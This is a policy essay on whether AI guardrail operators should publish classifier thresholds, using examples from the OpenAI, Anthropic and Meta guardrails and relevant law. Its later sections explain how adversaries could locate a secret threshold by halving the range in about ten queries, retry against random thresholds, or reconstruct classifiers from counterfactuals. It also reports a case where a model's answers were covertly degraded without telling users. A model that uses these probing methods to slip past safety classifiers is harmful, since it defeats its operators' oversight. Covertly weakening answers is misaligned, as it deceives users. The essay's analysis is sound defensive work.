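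The tax rule also allows secrecy only when a public official who answers to Congress and the courts finds that disclosure would do serious damage. A company that withholds its thresholds decides this for itself, and it has the motives for secrecy that Cofone and Strandburg describe. A rule closer to the tax rule would let a regulator decide whether publishing a particular threshold would do such damage.

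Kroll and colleagues suggest randomness as another defence. If a tax agency picks some returns by chance, evaders can lower their risk of an audit but can't remove it. Similarly, an operator could draw a new threshold for every message, anywhere between 0.60 and 0.70, and announce that it does so. In the invented example, each 0.01 of rewording within that range would raise the chance of passing by 10 percentage points. That is worth 1 unit on average, the same as its cost, so senders would gain nothing by rewording.

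A random threshold would block harmless messages scoring between 0.60 and 0.70 about half the time, and two people who sent the same words could get different answers. It would also do little to stop anyone who can try again. A harmful message that scores 0.69 has a 10% chance of passing each time, and an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Kroll and colleagues write that random decisions are also hard to check afterwards, because a dishonest official can choose a result and blame chance.

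*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) calls disclosing nothing about the basis for a decision "socially unacceptable". It proposes technical tools, such as cryptographic commitments, that would let outsiders verify that an operator followed a fixed rule without seeing the rule. In a reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, the law professor Pauline Kim (2017) argues that such tools can't guarantee that a system is unbiased, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code.

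### Open classifiers

Companies differ in how much of a guardrail they reveal. In late October 2025 OpenAI let anyone download the weights of two classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Weights are the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves. These classifiers judge content against a policy that the user writes, so a business can change its rules without training a new classifier.

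Nolan (2025) reported reactions to the tools' open release for Fortune in *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*. David Krueger, who teaches AI safety at Mila, a Canadian research institute, said that open release "can help attackers as well as defenders" and would make it easier to develop ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute in London expected some short-term pain but thought that sharing defences makes them stronger in the long run, because more experts can find and fix weaknesses. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought that determined attackers would succeed anyway. He said that he and his colleagues had accidentally found a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

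All three were talking about weights. Unlike a threshold alone, a copy of the classifier lets an adversary test as many drafts as they like without the operator seeing the failures. Krueger's warning therefore doesn't automatically apply to thresholds, and Mavroudis's reply doesn't apply well either. Security researchers can study weights and suggest repairs, but a number like 0.70 leaves little to repair. The public might use the number to argue that the operator has chosen the wrong balance of errors, which is a different kind of benefit.

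Where a business uses an open classifier that returns scores, such as the one Wang and Li released, its threshold may be one of the few things an adversary doesn't know. Withholding it makes gaming the classifier harder, but an adversary could still reword until the score was very low, which in the invented example took 25 units instead of 5. Secrecy would therefore deter only people unwilling to make the extra effort.

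### Trade secrets

Operators sometimes also give a commercial reason for secrecy. A company that has spent heavily on a classifier may not want competitors to copy it, and Kroll and colleagues accept that a lender, for example, has a legitimate interest in protecting its formula for judging applicants. This argument applies equally to thresholds for mild insults and for weapons, because it does not depend on whether users would game them.

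Cofone and Strandburg think the trade secrecy argument is often weak for decision systems, and strongest for very accurate ones that companies develop commercially. Society tolerates trade secrets mainly because they let inventors recover their investment, and the protection is normally limited because competitors may independently invent the same thing or reverse-engineer the product. Those limits work poorly for decision systems because outsiders see only scattered decisions, and the operator may be the only one with the data needed to build a rival. The secret can therefore last much longer than the original investment justifies. Buyers also struggle to judge the quality of such a system even after using it, so secrecy may benefit sellers of poor systems as well as good ones.

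The argument is even weaker for a threshold. Each guard has its own scale, so a rival that copied the number 0.68 from another company's malicious code filter would learn nothing about where to set its own. Alibaba's researchers published more than 1,200 thresholds with PGuard. A company has a better claim to protect its classifier, training data and calibration methods, and it can publish the threshold without revealing any of them. Competitors might infer from a full table of settings which harms worry the company's customers most, but a regulator could review the table in confidence.

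### When a fear of gaming is credible

Supporters of publication object that operators assert the danger of gaming far more often than they demonstrate it. Cofone and Strandburg note that people who raise this danger rarely explain why the harms of gaming should outweigh the benefits of disclosure. Supporters also cite a theoretical paper, *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme and colleagues, 2021), which found that transparency can improve accuracy when the operator designs the classifier to account for people's responses.

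Supporters of withholding can answer only with specific claims about gaming, and Cofone and Strandburg set out four conditions that such a claim must meet. The classifier must be imperfect enough to leave room for gaming. The disclosure must concern something that people can change. They must gain more from changing it than they give up. And the change must improve their result without making them any more deserving of it.

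Written content often meets the first three conditions. Anyone can rewrite a sentence, whereas job applicants can't change their age, and every classifier lets some harmful content through. Even so, an operator should be able to say who would use the number, what they would change and how much effort or money that would take. For a threshold, it also has to explain how those people would know their scores.

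Accurate classifiers are usually harder to game, because they tend to measure something close to the harm itself. Cofone and Strandburg describe an exception in which the police learn that only members of a gang use a certain hideout. Anyone who enters it is almost certainly a member, until the gang hears that the police know and moves somewhere else. A code word that only drug dealers use can likewise stop being a useful clue once the dealers learn that it gives them away. An operator has good reason to hide clues like these, but it can usually still publish the threshold.

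The fourth condition distinguishes harm that lies in the words themselves from harm that lies in the information they carry. With the first kind, rewording is more likely to count as compliance. If a user learns that a comment is over the threshold and turns an insult into a criticism, the rule has worked. With the second kind, rewording is more likely to count as gaming, because disguising a request for help with a weapon doesn't make the answer any less dangerous.

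The case for withholding a threshold is also stronger when the harm is more severe. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing the threshold for either insults or weapon instructions would let through 100 more harmful items a year. If one missed insult is half as bad as one wrongful block, the extra insults are as bad as 50 wrongful blocks, and public criticism of the threshold might easily prevent that many. If one missed set of weapon instructions is as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks, the extra instructions are as bad as a million. Few guardrails block a million harmless questions about weapons in a year, so publication could hardly prevent enough wrongful blocks to make up for the harm. Even a 1% chance of that harm would count as much as 10,000 wrongful blocks.

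A platform can delete an insult after someone reports it. When a chatbot gives one person dangerous instructions in a private conversation, other people may never see them, and the operator can't make the person forget. A weapons filter also affects fewer lawful speakers. It mainly inconveniences smaller groups such as chemists, historians and novelists, while rules on hateful or abusive comments touch a great deal of political speech, as they did in Gaza.

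Trager's remark about determined attackers complicates this argument. People seeking the means to kill on a large scale may badly want to get past a guardrail, and they will work harder than a bored troll to discover a secret threshold or get around it. Secrecy may therefore be least reliable against the gravest harms, where it is most valuable. It may still stop those who are less capable or less patient, and a supporter of withholding can reasonably argue that stopping some of them is worth the loss of public debate about one number.

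Other categories fall in between. Fraud does less damage per case than a weapon, but fraudsters are numerous and work at it full time, like the tax evaders the audit rule targets. Terrorism content is harder to place because it includes both recruitment material and ordinary argument about a war. If the law let operators withhold thresholds only for grave harms, they would have a reason to classify borderline speech as terrorism content, so someone else would have to decide which categories qualify.

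## Publishing the policy while withholding the numbers

Under a middle course, the operator would publish everything about its guardrail that it can explain in words and withhold the numbers the software uses. Supporters of this approach would treat every category alike, so nobody would have to decide which harms are grave enough to justify secrecy.

### Where the line falls

Under the middle course, the operator tells the public that it has a guardrail, which categories of harm the guardrail looks for, and what happens to flagged content. It gives examples of what each category includes and leaves out. It tells users when the guardrail has acted on their content and how to object. It also explains how it sets its thresholds, including who approves them, which kind of error it tries harder to avoid in each category, and when it last changed them. It withholds the thresholds themselves, the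 scores of individual messages, and usually the classifier. Operators may publish or withhold error rates.

A chatbot company could, for example, keep its threshold of 0.35 secret but announce that it would rather refuse many harmless questions about nerve agents than answer one harmful one, that its safety committee approved the threshold in March, and that anyone it refuses can ask for a human review.

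*Trade-offs in transparency*, a policy statement by the Vietnamese software vendor Bizzi, contains the rule almost word for word. Bizzi's AI processes business documents and looks for anomalies in transactions. The company publishes "the categories of signals the AI uses and the general shape of its thresholds" but not the values, which would show people with something to hide how to stay below them. It also discloses that its AI has standing instructions, but not what they contain. Bizzi calls the part it publishes "behaviour transparency" and the part it withholds "implementation transparency".

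A threshold is hard to place on either side of that division because it is an implementation detail, but changing it changes what the system does to people, as it did to Meta's users in October 2023. Bizzi also doesn't say what the general shape of a threshold is. The phrase could mean that large payments get closer scrutiny than small ones, or only that thresholds exist.

Supporters of publishing the policy but withholding the numbers argue that a written description is more useful to users. A nurse who reads that a chatbot allows questions about overdoses can act on that, but a threshold of 0.35 is no use to her unless she knows how her question will score. A description also stays accurate for longer, because an operator that retrains its classifier may have to replace hundreds of thresholds without changing its rule against helping people make nerve agents.

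### The example of credit scoring

The US credit industry has long used a similar compromise. Fair Isaac, the company that makes the widely used FICO score, tells borrowers that payment history makes up about 35% of the score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types 10% each. It keeps the formula secret, so borrowers know that a missed payment will lower their score but not by how many points.

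US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants more. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to the main reasons for the decision, and it isn't enough for a lender to say only that they failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose that score and the key factors that lowered it. Neither rule requires the lender to publish the lowest score it accepts.

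Regulation B supports publishing the policy while withholding the numbers, because it treats a reason as more useful than the fact of falling short. A user who learns that a guardrail misclassified a question as a request to write malware can explain the question better next time, but couldn't work out what was wrong from only a score of 0.72 against a threshold of 0.70.

But rejected borrowers receive their scores, and guardrail users don't under the middle course. Disclosing a score is safer in credit because the usual ways to raise it, such as paying bills on time, take months and also make the borrower a better risk. If guardrails disclosed scores, someone rewriting a harmful request could check each new version within seconds. Even in credit, people exploited the published factors. A long credit history counts in a borrower's favour, so some borrowers paid strangers to add them to old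 card accounts, and Fair Isaac redesigned its formula in 2008 to reduce the effect.

### What AI companies document

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell guardrails that business customers can adjust, mostly by choosing a word rather than a number. The table shows the main settings in the companies' developer documentation as of 2025.

| Product | What the classifier rates | Strictest setting | Most lenient setting that still blocks |
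|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence that the content is harmful | High (blocks at low, medium or high confidence) | Low (blocks at high confidence only) |
| Google's Gemini API | Probability that the content is unsafe | Block low and above | Block only high |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Severity of the content | Low (blocks low, medium or high severity) | High (blocks high severity only) |

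A customer who picked "high" would get Amazon's strictest filter but Microsoft's most lenient one. Microsoft's classifier also rates how severe content is, while Amazon's and Google's rate how likely it is to be harmful. A comment that is certainly an insult, but a mild one, could therefore be high on Google's scale and low on Microsoft's.

The vendor decides which classifier scores count as low, medium or high, so none of these settings is itself a score threshold. Suppose a vendor counts scores from 0.40 to 0.70 as medium, and a customer blocks medium and above. The customer's threshold is then 0.40. If the vendor later starts medium at 0.50, the customer's guardrail becomes more lenient, although the setting still reads "medium". The customer's users know even less, since a bank that adds a chatbot to its website, for example, doesn't need to tell visitors which setting it chose.

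OpenAI gives developers more detail in its moderation service, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category along with a yes-or-no flag. Developers can ignore the flag and set their own thresholds, though OpenAI has warned that they may need to recalibrate when it updates the model. In 2025 its documentation did not give the thresholds for OpenAI's own flag. The strict version of the middle course also withholds the scores.

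Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers no such scores, but it now explains its refusals more fully than it used to. In 2025, when a classifier stopped an answer partway through, Anthropic sent developers only a refusal marker. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, an Anthropic help page from the same period, did say that the filters covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it acknowledged that they sometimes blocked legitimate requests.

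By September 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed five categories:

- cyber harm
- biological harm
- help with developing competing AI models
- attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning
- other harms that break the company's usage policy

A refusal normally includes its category and a one-sentence explanation, but no score. Some refusals fit no named category, and these include no explanation either. If the developer has turned on fallback, the response also names the model that answered. Anthropic doesn't publish the default list of which model takes over from which, so developers learn that from the responses.

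The billing rules on the same page reveal a little about errors. Anthropic usually charges nothing for a request that it refuses before the model has written anything. It does charge for these refusals in the categories covering biology, competing models and internal reasoning, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose those three because it measures few false positives in them. A reader can infer that cyber refusals include more mistakes, but not how many more. The number could also be low because few people send requests in a category, rather than because the classifier is accurate. Charging makes probing more expensive for adversaries, but a biologist whose harmless question Anthropic refuses may also have to pay.

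### The Claude Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It offered the same model with fewer guardrails to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5. In its launch post, Anthropic named three areas that Fable 5's new classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it, and Anthropic promised to tell users when this happened. The company had tuned the classifiers cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. It said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

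That figure is a trigger rate, which counts correct and mistaken flags together. SecurityBrief US quoted a security practitioner who mistook it for a false positive rate. The practitioner's team had seen legitimate security prompts trigger the fallback much more often. The two rates would be close if nearly all sessions were harmless, but an average over all users is a poor guide to the rate for any one profession. If 4% of sessions concerned security work and the guardrail triggered in every one of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

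Other users had the same problem in biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model. IlSoftware.it, an Italian technology site, reported that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz had triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Some observers guessed that the system was also assessing people's earlier conversations and profiles, but they could not check because Anthropic had not given full technical details.

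Anthropic described a fourth safeguard on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety testing, but the launch post did not mention it. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an Interconnects post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reproduced the passage. The safeguard covered requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without the user knowing, by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or applying a small amount of extra training.

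Anthropic explained that it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. In the passage that Willison (2026) quoted, the company estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. But if every organization sent the same amount of traffic, and all the affected requests came from 0.1% of them, Anthropic would have weakened 30% of the answers the affected organizations received.

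*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that AI researchers and policy experts were attacking the plan within hours. Lambert called it appalling that Anthropic would undermine his access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. According to Understanding AI, critics also feared that academics would not be able to test the model properly.

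Anthropic changed course late on 10 June, the day after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced its explanation. "Visible safeguards can be probed", the company wrote, so they have to be robust, which takes time. It had believed that a hidden safeguard could be more narrowly targeted, allowing it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. It now called this the wrong tradeoff and apologized. Anthropic said it would visibly send flagged requests about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology, and give developers a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

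On 11 June Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) to match. The card now explains that people using the company's apps get an automatic fallback and a notice naming the fallback model. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a category, unless they have turned on fallback. Lambert added a note to his post that welcomed the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison was glad that the safeguard had become visible but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

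### The least that people need to be told

Before anyone complained, Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that the hidden safeguard existed, which requests it covered, roughly how much traffic it affected and even what techniques it used. But it didn't notify users when the safeguard had weakened their answers. A public document can't replace that notice, because an engineer can't learn from it whether the safeguard affected the particular answer she received.

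A secretly weakened answer can also do more harm than a refusal. An engineer who gets a refusal can ask another model or a colleague. If she gets a plausible but deliberately poor suggestion, she may spend a week following it and blame herself or the model. A researcher testing Fable 5 might publish results that understate its abilities.

Hiding the safeguard would also have hidden its mistakes from Anthropic. When people complain about a fallback notice on a question about protein, the company can correct the classifier. If they hadn't known that a safeguard had acted, they couldn't have reported the error, and Anthropic's claim of very few false positives would have rested mostly on its own tests.

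The company's argument for secrecy still has some merit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hidden safeguard would wrongly weaken 100 answers a week, while a visible one would have to be broader and would wrongly send 500 requests a week to Opus 4.8. The visible safeguard is better only if an undetected bad answer does more than five times as much harm as a visible fallback. That seems likely when the fallback model is nearly as good and the user can go elsewhere. It is less clear when the visible safeguard refuses outright and the user has nowhere else to ask.

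A useful notice also has to identify what the user received. Independent comparisons of models depend on this, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model had answered them. According to Anthropic's later documentation, each response names the model. Anthropic also distinguishes a classifier's block from a refusal by the model itself, which matters to someone who wants to object because the two have different causes and need different fixes.

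None of the critics in Goldman's report asked for the classifier's threshold. This is some evidence that users care more about being notified than about knowing the threshold, but these critics were well-known AI researchers and policy experts, not typical users. Their complaints reached a large audience within hours, and many of the critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. A benefits claimant whose chatbot gave worse answers without notice would have found it much harder to get the policy changed.

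### Describing a change without giving the setting

Fable 5's return to service that summer shows how much an operator can explain without giving a threshold. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to the model after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and that the classifier would also flag harmless coding requests more often.

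The same post describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks to be surer of catching harmful ones. Anthropic said it had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. Its diagram of the change shows the boundary moving but has no scale, so readers could learn why the margin grew but not by how much.

In a further post, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to do with four groups of requests.

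| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

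The list is useful to a penetration tester, who now knows that Fable 5 will refuse much of their work and that the refusals are intentional. It is less useful to someone who scans public systems for a living, because "a large fraction" could mean a fifth or four-fifths of requests.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), Anthropic reported that an update to its biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the rules that the classifier learns from, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. It said the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and on research with both good and dangerous uses, including virology and toxicology. It gave no figure for how much harmful content the new version missed.

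Retraining changes the scores, so the threshold may have been the same before and after the update, for example 0.50. Publishing it could then have suggested that nothing had changed, even though users were seeing about one-seventh as many biology fallbacks as before. At Meta, by contrast, the threshold changed while the written rules stayed the same. An operator can cover both cases without disclosing the threshold by reporting how much its flags have risen or fallen in each category.

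### Laws that take the middle course

Lawmakers in the EU and California have adopted versions of this compromise, and none of their rules require companies to publish guardrail thresholds. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs online platforms and other intermediaries, covers most of the policy structure. Article 14 requires services to explain in their terms and conditions which tools they use to moderate content, including algorithms and human review, and how their complaints procedure works. Article 15 requires most services to report publicly at least once a year on their automated moderation, including its purposes, indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error.

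Article 17 requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict what those users posted. The statement has to give the rule, the facts behind the decision, the part automated tools played and the ways to challenge the decision. With such a statement, the person who posted the Al-Shifa Hospital video would have learned that software had removed it and under which rule, but not necessarily that Meta had lowered its threshold the month before. The article requires reasons that are as precise as reasonably possible, so a user could argue that a recent change of threshold is one of the relevant facts, though the text doesn't settle this.

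Article 17 also exempts platforms from giving reasons when they remove deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam. Spammers could use those reasons to improve their next attempt. The three articles were written for services that carry or store users' content, so they fit a social network better than a chatbot.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier AI models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The thresholds in SB 53 concern how dangerous a model's abilities are, not the classifier score that triggers a guardrail.

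Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Such published documents are now familiar in the industry. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 links to a redacted version of the company's August 2026 risk report.

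When a developer marks a redaction and explains it, readers know that something is missing and can dispute the reason. But SB 53 requires an explanation only for what a developer cuts from a document, so a developer that never wrote its classifier thresholds into its framework doesn't have to explain their absence. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring operators to list the settings they withhold, without their values.

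The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for more disclosure to regulators than to the public. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety frameworks and reports on their most capable models. They also agree to publish summaries where the public needs the information to assess or reduce systemic risks, but they may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A guardrail threshold could fall under either exception, so a company could keep it from the public while giving regulators a fuller account of the safeguards around it.

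### Objections from both sides

Supporters of publication object that the withheld number, more than the published rules, determines what gets blocked. Two companies could adopt Anthropic's list of cybersecurity rules word for word, and one could block 10% of low-risk requests while the other blocked 90%. The first company could also move from 10% to 90% overnight without changing its published policy.

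An operator can meet part of this objection by publishing the judgement behind the threshold. It could announce how many wrongful blocks it would accept to avoid one missed set of weapon instructions, or one missed insult. People could then argue about those ratios without understanding the classifier's scale, and the ratios would stay the same when the operator retrained the classifier.

But publishing the weights may reveal the threshold. If the scores are accurate probabilities, counting one miss as heavily as ten wrongful blocks implies a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09. The threshold stays secret only if the classifier scores on its own scale, as each version of PGuard does. Outsiders also can't confirm that the operator follows the weights it announced, so someone with access would have to check.

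People who favour withholding object that the policy's structure helps adversaries even without the numbers. Adversaries can learn from a list of permitted requests how to disguise harmful ones, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research. If a refusal names its category, the sender also learns which classifier to work around. Each notice confirms that an attempt has failed, which was the reason Anthropic gave for hiding its safeguard on AI development.

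An adversary already knows much of what the structure reveals. Someone who asks for ransomware, for example, knows that the request is forbidden and which category it belongs to. The list is most useful to people who couldn't have guessed whether their requests were allowed, such as penetration testers. The operator can also keep its categories broad, so that a refusal is labeled "cyber" without identifying the phrase or feature that caused it.

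Publishing the clues a classifier uses, such as the drug dealers' code word, poses a more serious risk than publishing only the harms it is meant to stop. Bizzi's promise to publish the categories of signals its AI uses could reveal more than a list of harms would, depending on how broad those categories are. A careful version of the middle course would be to publish the harms and keep the clues confidential.

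### A model notice

The following notice, for an imaginary chatbot called Harbour Chat with invented figures, follows that version of the middle course.

> Harbour Chat uses software to screen users' messages and its own answers for material that could help someone build weapons, attack computer systems, commit fraud or find a person's private address. The rules page gives examples of what each category allows and forbids. If the software flags a request about weapons or computer attacks, a less capable model answers it. In the other categories, you will get no answer. You will always see a notice that names the category and any model that took over, or a notice that the main model declined the request on its own. Harbour Chat never secretly weakens an answer. The software makes mistakes, and the company accepts many wrongful flags to avoid one dangerous answer about weapons, but fewer for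 fraud. Between January and June the software flagged 0.8% of conversations. You can object by selecting "Review this decision", and a person will reply within three working days. The head of safety approves every threshold. Harbour Chat announces any update that changes the number of flags in a category by more than a tenth, and gives the size of the change. It last did so on 4 May, when flags for computer attacks fell by 30%. Harbour Chat does not publish its thresholds or individual scores, because people could use them to adjust harmful requests until they pass. The regulator can inspect both.

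## Whether a withheld threshold stays secret

Harbour Chat withholds its thresholds and scores, but it can't hide its decisions, because users can see whether they got an answer. Anyone who sends enough messages can therefore learn something about where the thresholds lie, and how much they learn depends on what else they can see.

### What an adversary can see

| What the adversary has | Can they work out the threshold? | What they would gain if the operator published it |
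|---|---|---|
| Scores and decisions | Yes, from about ten well-chosen messages | Very little |
| Decisions only | No, but they can learn which texts pass | Little, because they can't tell how far a text is from the line |
| A copy of the classifier, and decisions | Yes, from about ten well-chosen messages | They could skip those ten messages |
| A copy of the classifier, but no decisions | No | A great deal, because they could check every draft in private |

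The figure of ten comes from repeated halving. Suppose the threshold is 0.70, and the adversary knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. A message that scores 0.50 passes, so the threshold is above 0.50. A message that scores 0.75 fails, so the threshold is 0.75 or lower. Each further answer halves the remaining range, so after ten answers it is 1/1,024 wide, or about 0.001.

Ten messages is the adversary's best case, because it requires messages with roughly the right scores. If the scores are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the adversary can only tell that the threshold lies between the highest score that passed and the lowest that failed. After N messages, that gap averages about 2/(N + 1), so narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 messages, which is still a small number for a computer program. OpenAI's moderation service returns both a score and a flag, so a developer who records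 ordinary traffic could estimate the thresholds that OpenAI left out of its documentation.

Most chatbot users see whether a message was blocked but not its score, so a published threshold wouldn't tell them how close a blocked message came to passing. They can still find wordings that pass by trial and error, and an adversary who has found one no longer needs the threshold. Withholding the threshold therefore adds little protection when scores are hidden.

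The threshold is most useful to someone with a copy of the classifier, who can use both to check drafts in private. Without the threshold, the same person has to send about ten messages to find it. In the example above, five of the ten would fail, which gives the operator five chances to notice.

A secret threshold is safest when the adversary can't observe decisions at all, such as when a platform quietly shows a post to fewer people. But honest users can't observe those decisions either, and that complaint led Anthropic to make its hidden safeguard on Fable 5 visible.

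### Opposite defences for two kinds of adversary

An adversary who has neither the scores nor a copy of the classifier can try to build a copy from the operator's answers. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares this learning adversary with a gaming adversary, who already knows the classifier and wants to get something past it.

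In Gaikwad's model, the operator can accept an input, reject it or abstain. Abstaining could mean sending the input to a human reviewer or asking for more documents. The operator must answer truthfully whenever it accepts or rejects, and it can abstain on only a limited share of ordinary traffic, so its only choice is which inputs to abstain on.

Gaikwad's example is a fraud filter that gives each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1 and accepts those below a threshold. The filter may send 30% of transactions to review. It picks them by chance under a random rule, while under a borderline rule it picks those with scores closest to the threshold.

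The borderline rule stops the gaming adversary because it sends every transaction just under the threshold to review. The random rule accepts 70% of those transactions on the first attempt, so three attempts give an adversary a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. In Gaikwad's simulations on two datasets, gaming adversaries with up to 50 attempts each always succeeded against the random rule and never against the borderline rule.

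Random review can work better than borderline review against an adversary who is trying to learn the threshold. Under the borderline rule, the adversary can infer from a review that the threshold is close by, while a review under the random rule reveals nothing about it. An operator that keeps its classifier and threshold secret may therefore do better to choose cases at random, while one that has published them has reason to review borderline cases. With random selection, however, reviewers spend much of their time on obvious cases while doubtful ones go through unreviewed.

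Gaikwad calculates how the number of queries a learning adversary needs grows under each rule:

- random rule: Θ(d/ε)
- borderline rule: Θ(d log(1/ε))

ε (epsilon) is the share of inputs on which the adversary's copy may disagree with the original. d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of classifier is. It is the largest number of examples that classifiers of that type can sort into two groups in every possible way. A single threshold on a score has a VC dimension of 1. Θ (theta) means "grows in proportion to", ignoring constant factors and some slowly growing ones.

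The table sets those factors to one and d to 10, so only the growth matters.

| Permitted disagreement, ε | Random rule | Borderline rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 33 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 66 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 100 |

Each tenfold gain in accuracy takes ten times as many queries under the random rule, but only about 33 more under the borderline rule.

The rate for the random rule is a worst case, and for some combinations of classifier and traffic the two rates differ only by constant factors. Gaikwad also points out that the gap disappears in one dimension, as in the fraud example, if the adversary can choose each query based on earlier answers. Each acceptance or rejection shows which side of the threshold a score is on, so the adversary can find the threshold under either rule by repeatedly halving the range where it could lie. An adversary who can see the scores and wants only the threshold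 is in this position, so choosing a different review rule won't protect the threshold once the scores are visible.

A wide review band gives a withheld threshold some protection. If every message scoring between 0.60 and 0.80 goes to review, someone whose message is reviewed can tell only that the threshold is somewhere in that range. But someone who can see scores could look for the edges of the band instead. Honest users whose messages fall inside the band also have to wait for a person to review them.

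Gaikwad reviews earlier research showing that people can reconstruct classifiers from accept-or-reject answers alone. Gaikwad's own experiments measured how much faster reconstruction is with extra information. They covered seven tasks, including recognizing toxic comments, and used only logistic regression, a simple type of classifier. One adversary received only the answers to random queries, while another also received a counterfactual for each query, the nearest input that would have received the opposite answer.

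The adversary with counterfactuals needed between about 5 and 200 times fewer queries than one with random queries to build a copy that agreed with the original 98% of the time. The gap reached 200-fold on two tasks, one of which was toxic comments. The preprint's abstract describes this as an advantage over a published extraction method, but the 200-fold figure in the results is relative to random queries. Gaikwad tested the published method, ActiveThief, on only one task, predicting people's incomes. After 1,000 queries on that task, the copy disagreed with the original on 2.4% of cases with random queries, 0.6% with ActiveThief and 0.1% with counterfactuals.

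The experiments used counterfactuals, which reveal more than borderline reviews do, so they don't show how much adversaries could learn from a review queue. They are more directly relevant to the explanations that operators give users. "Your message would have passed without the second sentence" is a counterfactual, and it is probably the explanation an honest user would find most helpful. Adversaries learn much less when an operator names only the category of harm.

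### Querying on a large scale

Some organizations can send far more queries than any of these calculations require. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Fortune (2026) reported the figures as Anthropic's allegation.

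Anthropic accused the companies of copying its models, not of looking for guardrail thresholds. Its figures still show that limits on individual accounts may not stop a well-funded group. According to Anthropic, one reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

A competitor's model is worth a great deal of money, so we can't infer from these campaigns how many queries a fraudster would send to get a scam message past a filter. The campaigns were also easier to spot than a search for a threshold, which might involve only ten messages from one account. Anthropic looked for huge numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, and it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running.

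### Slowing the search, and what it costs honest users

Hiding scores makes probing harder because the prober then learns only whether each message passed. It also makes decisions harder for users to contest, since they can't tell how close the decision was. Business customers also can't set their own thresholds, as they can with OpenAI's moderation service.

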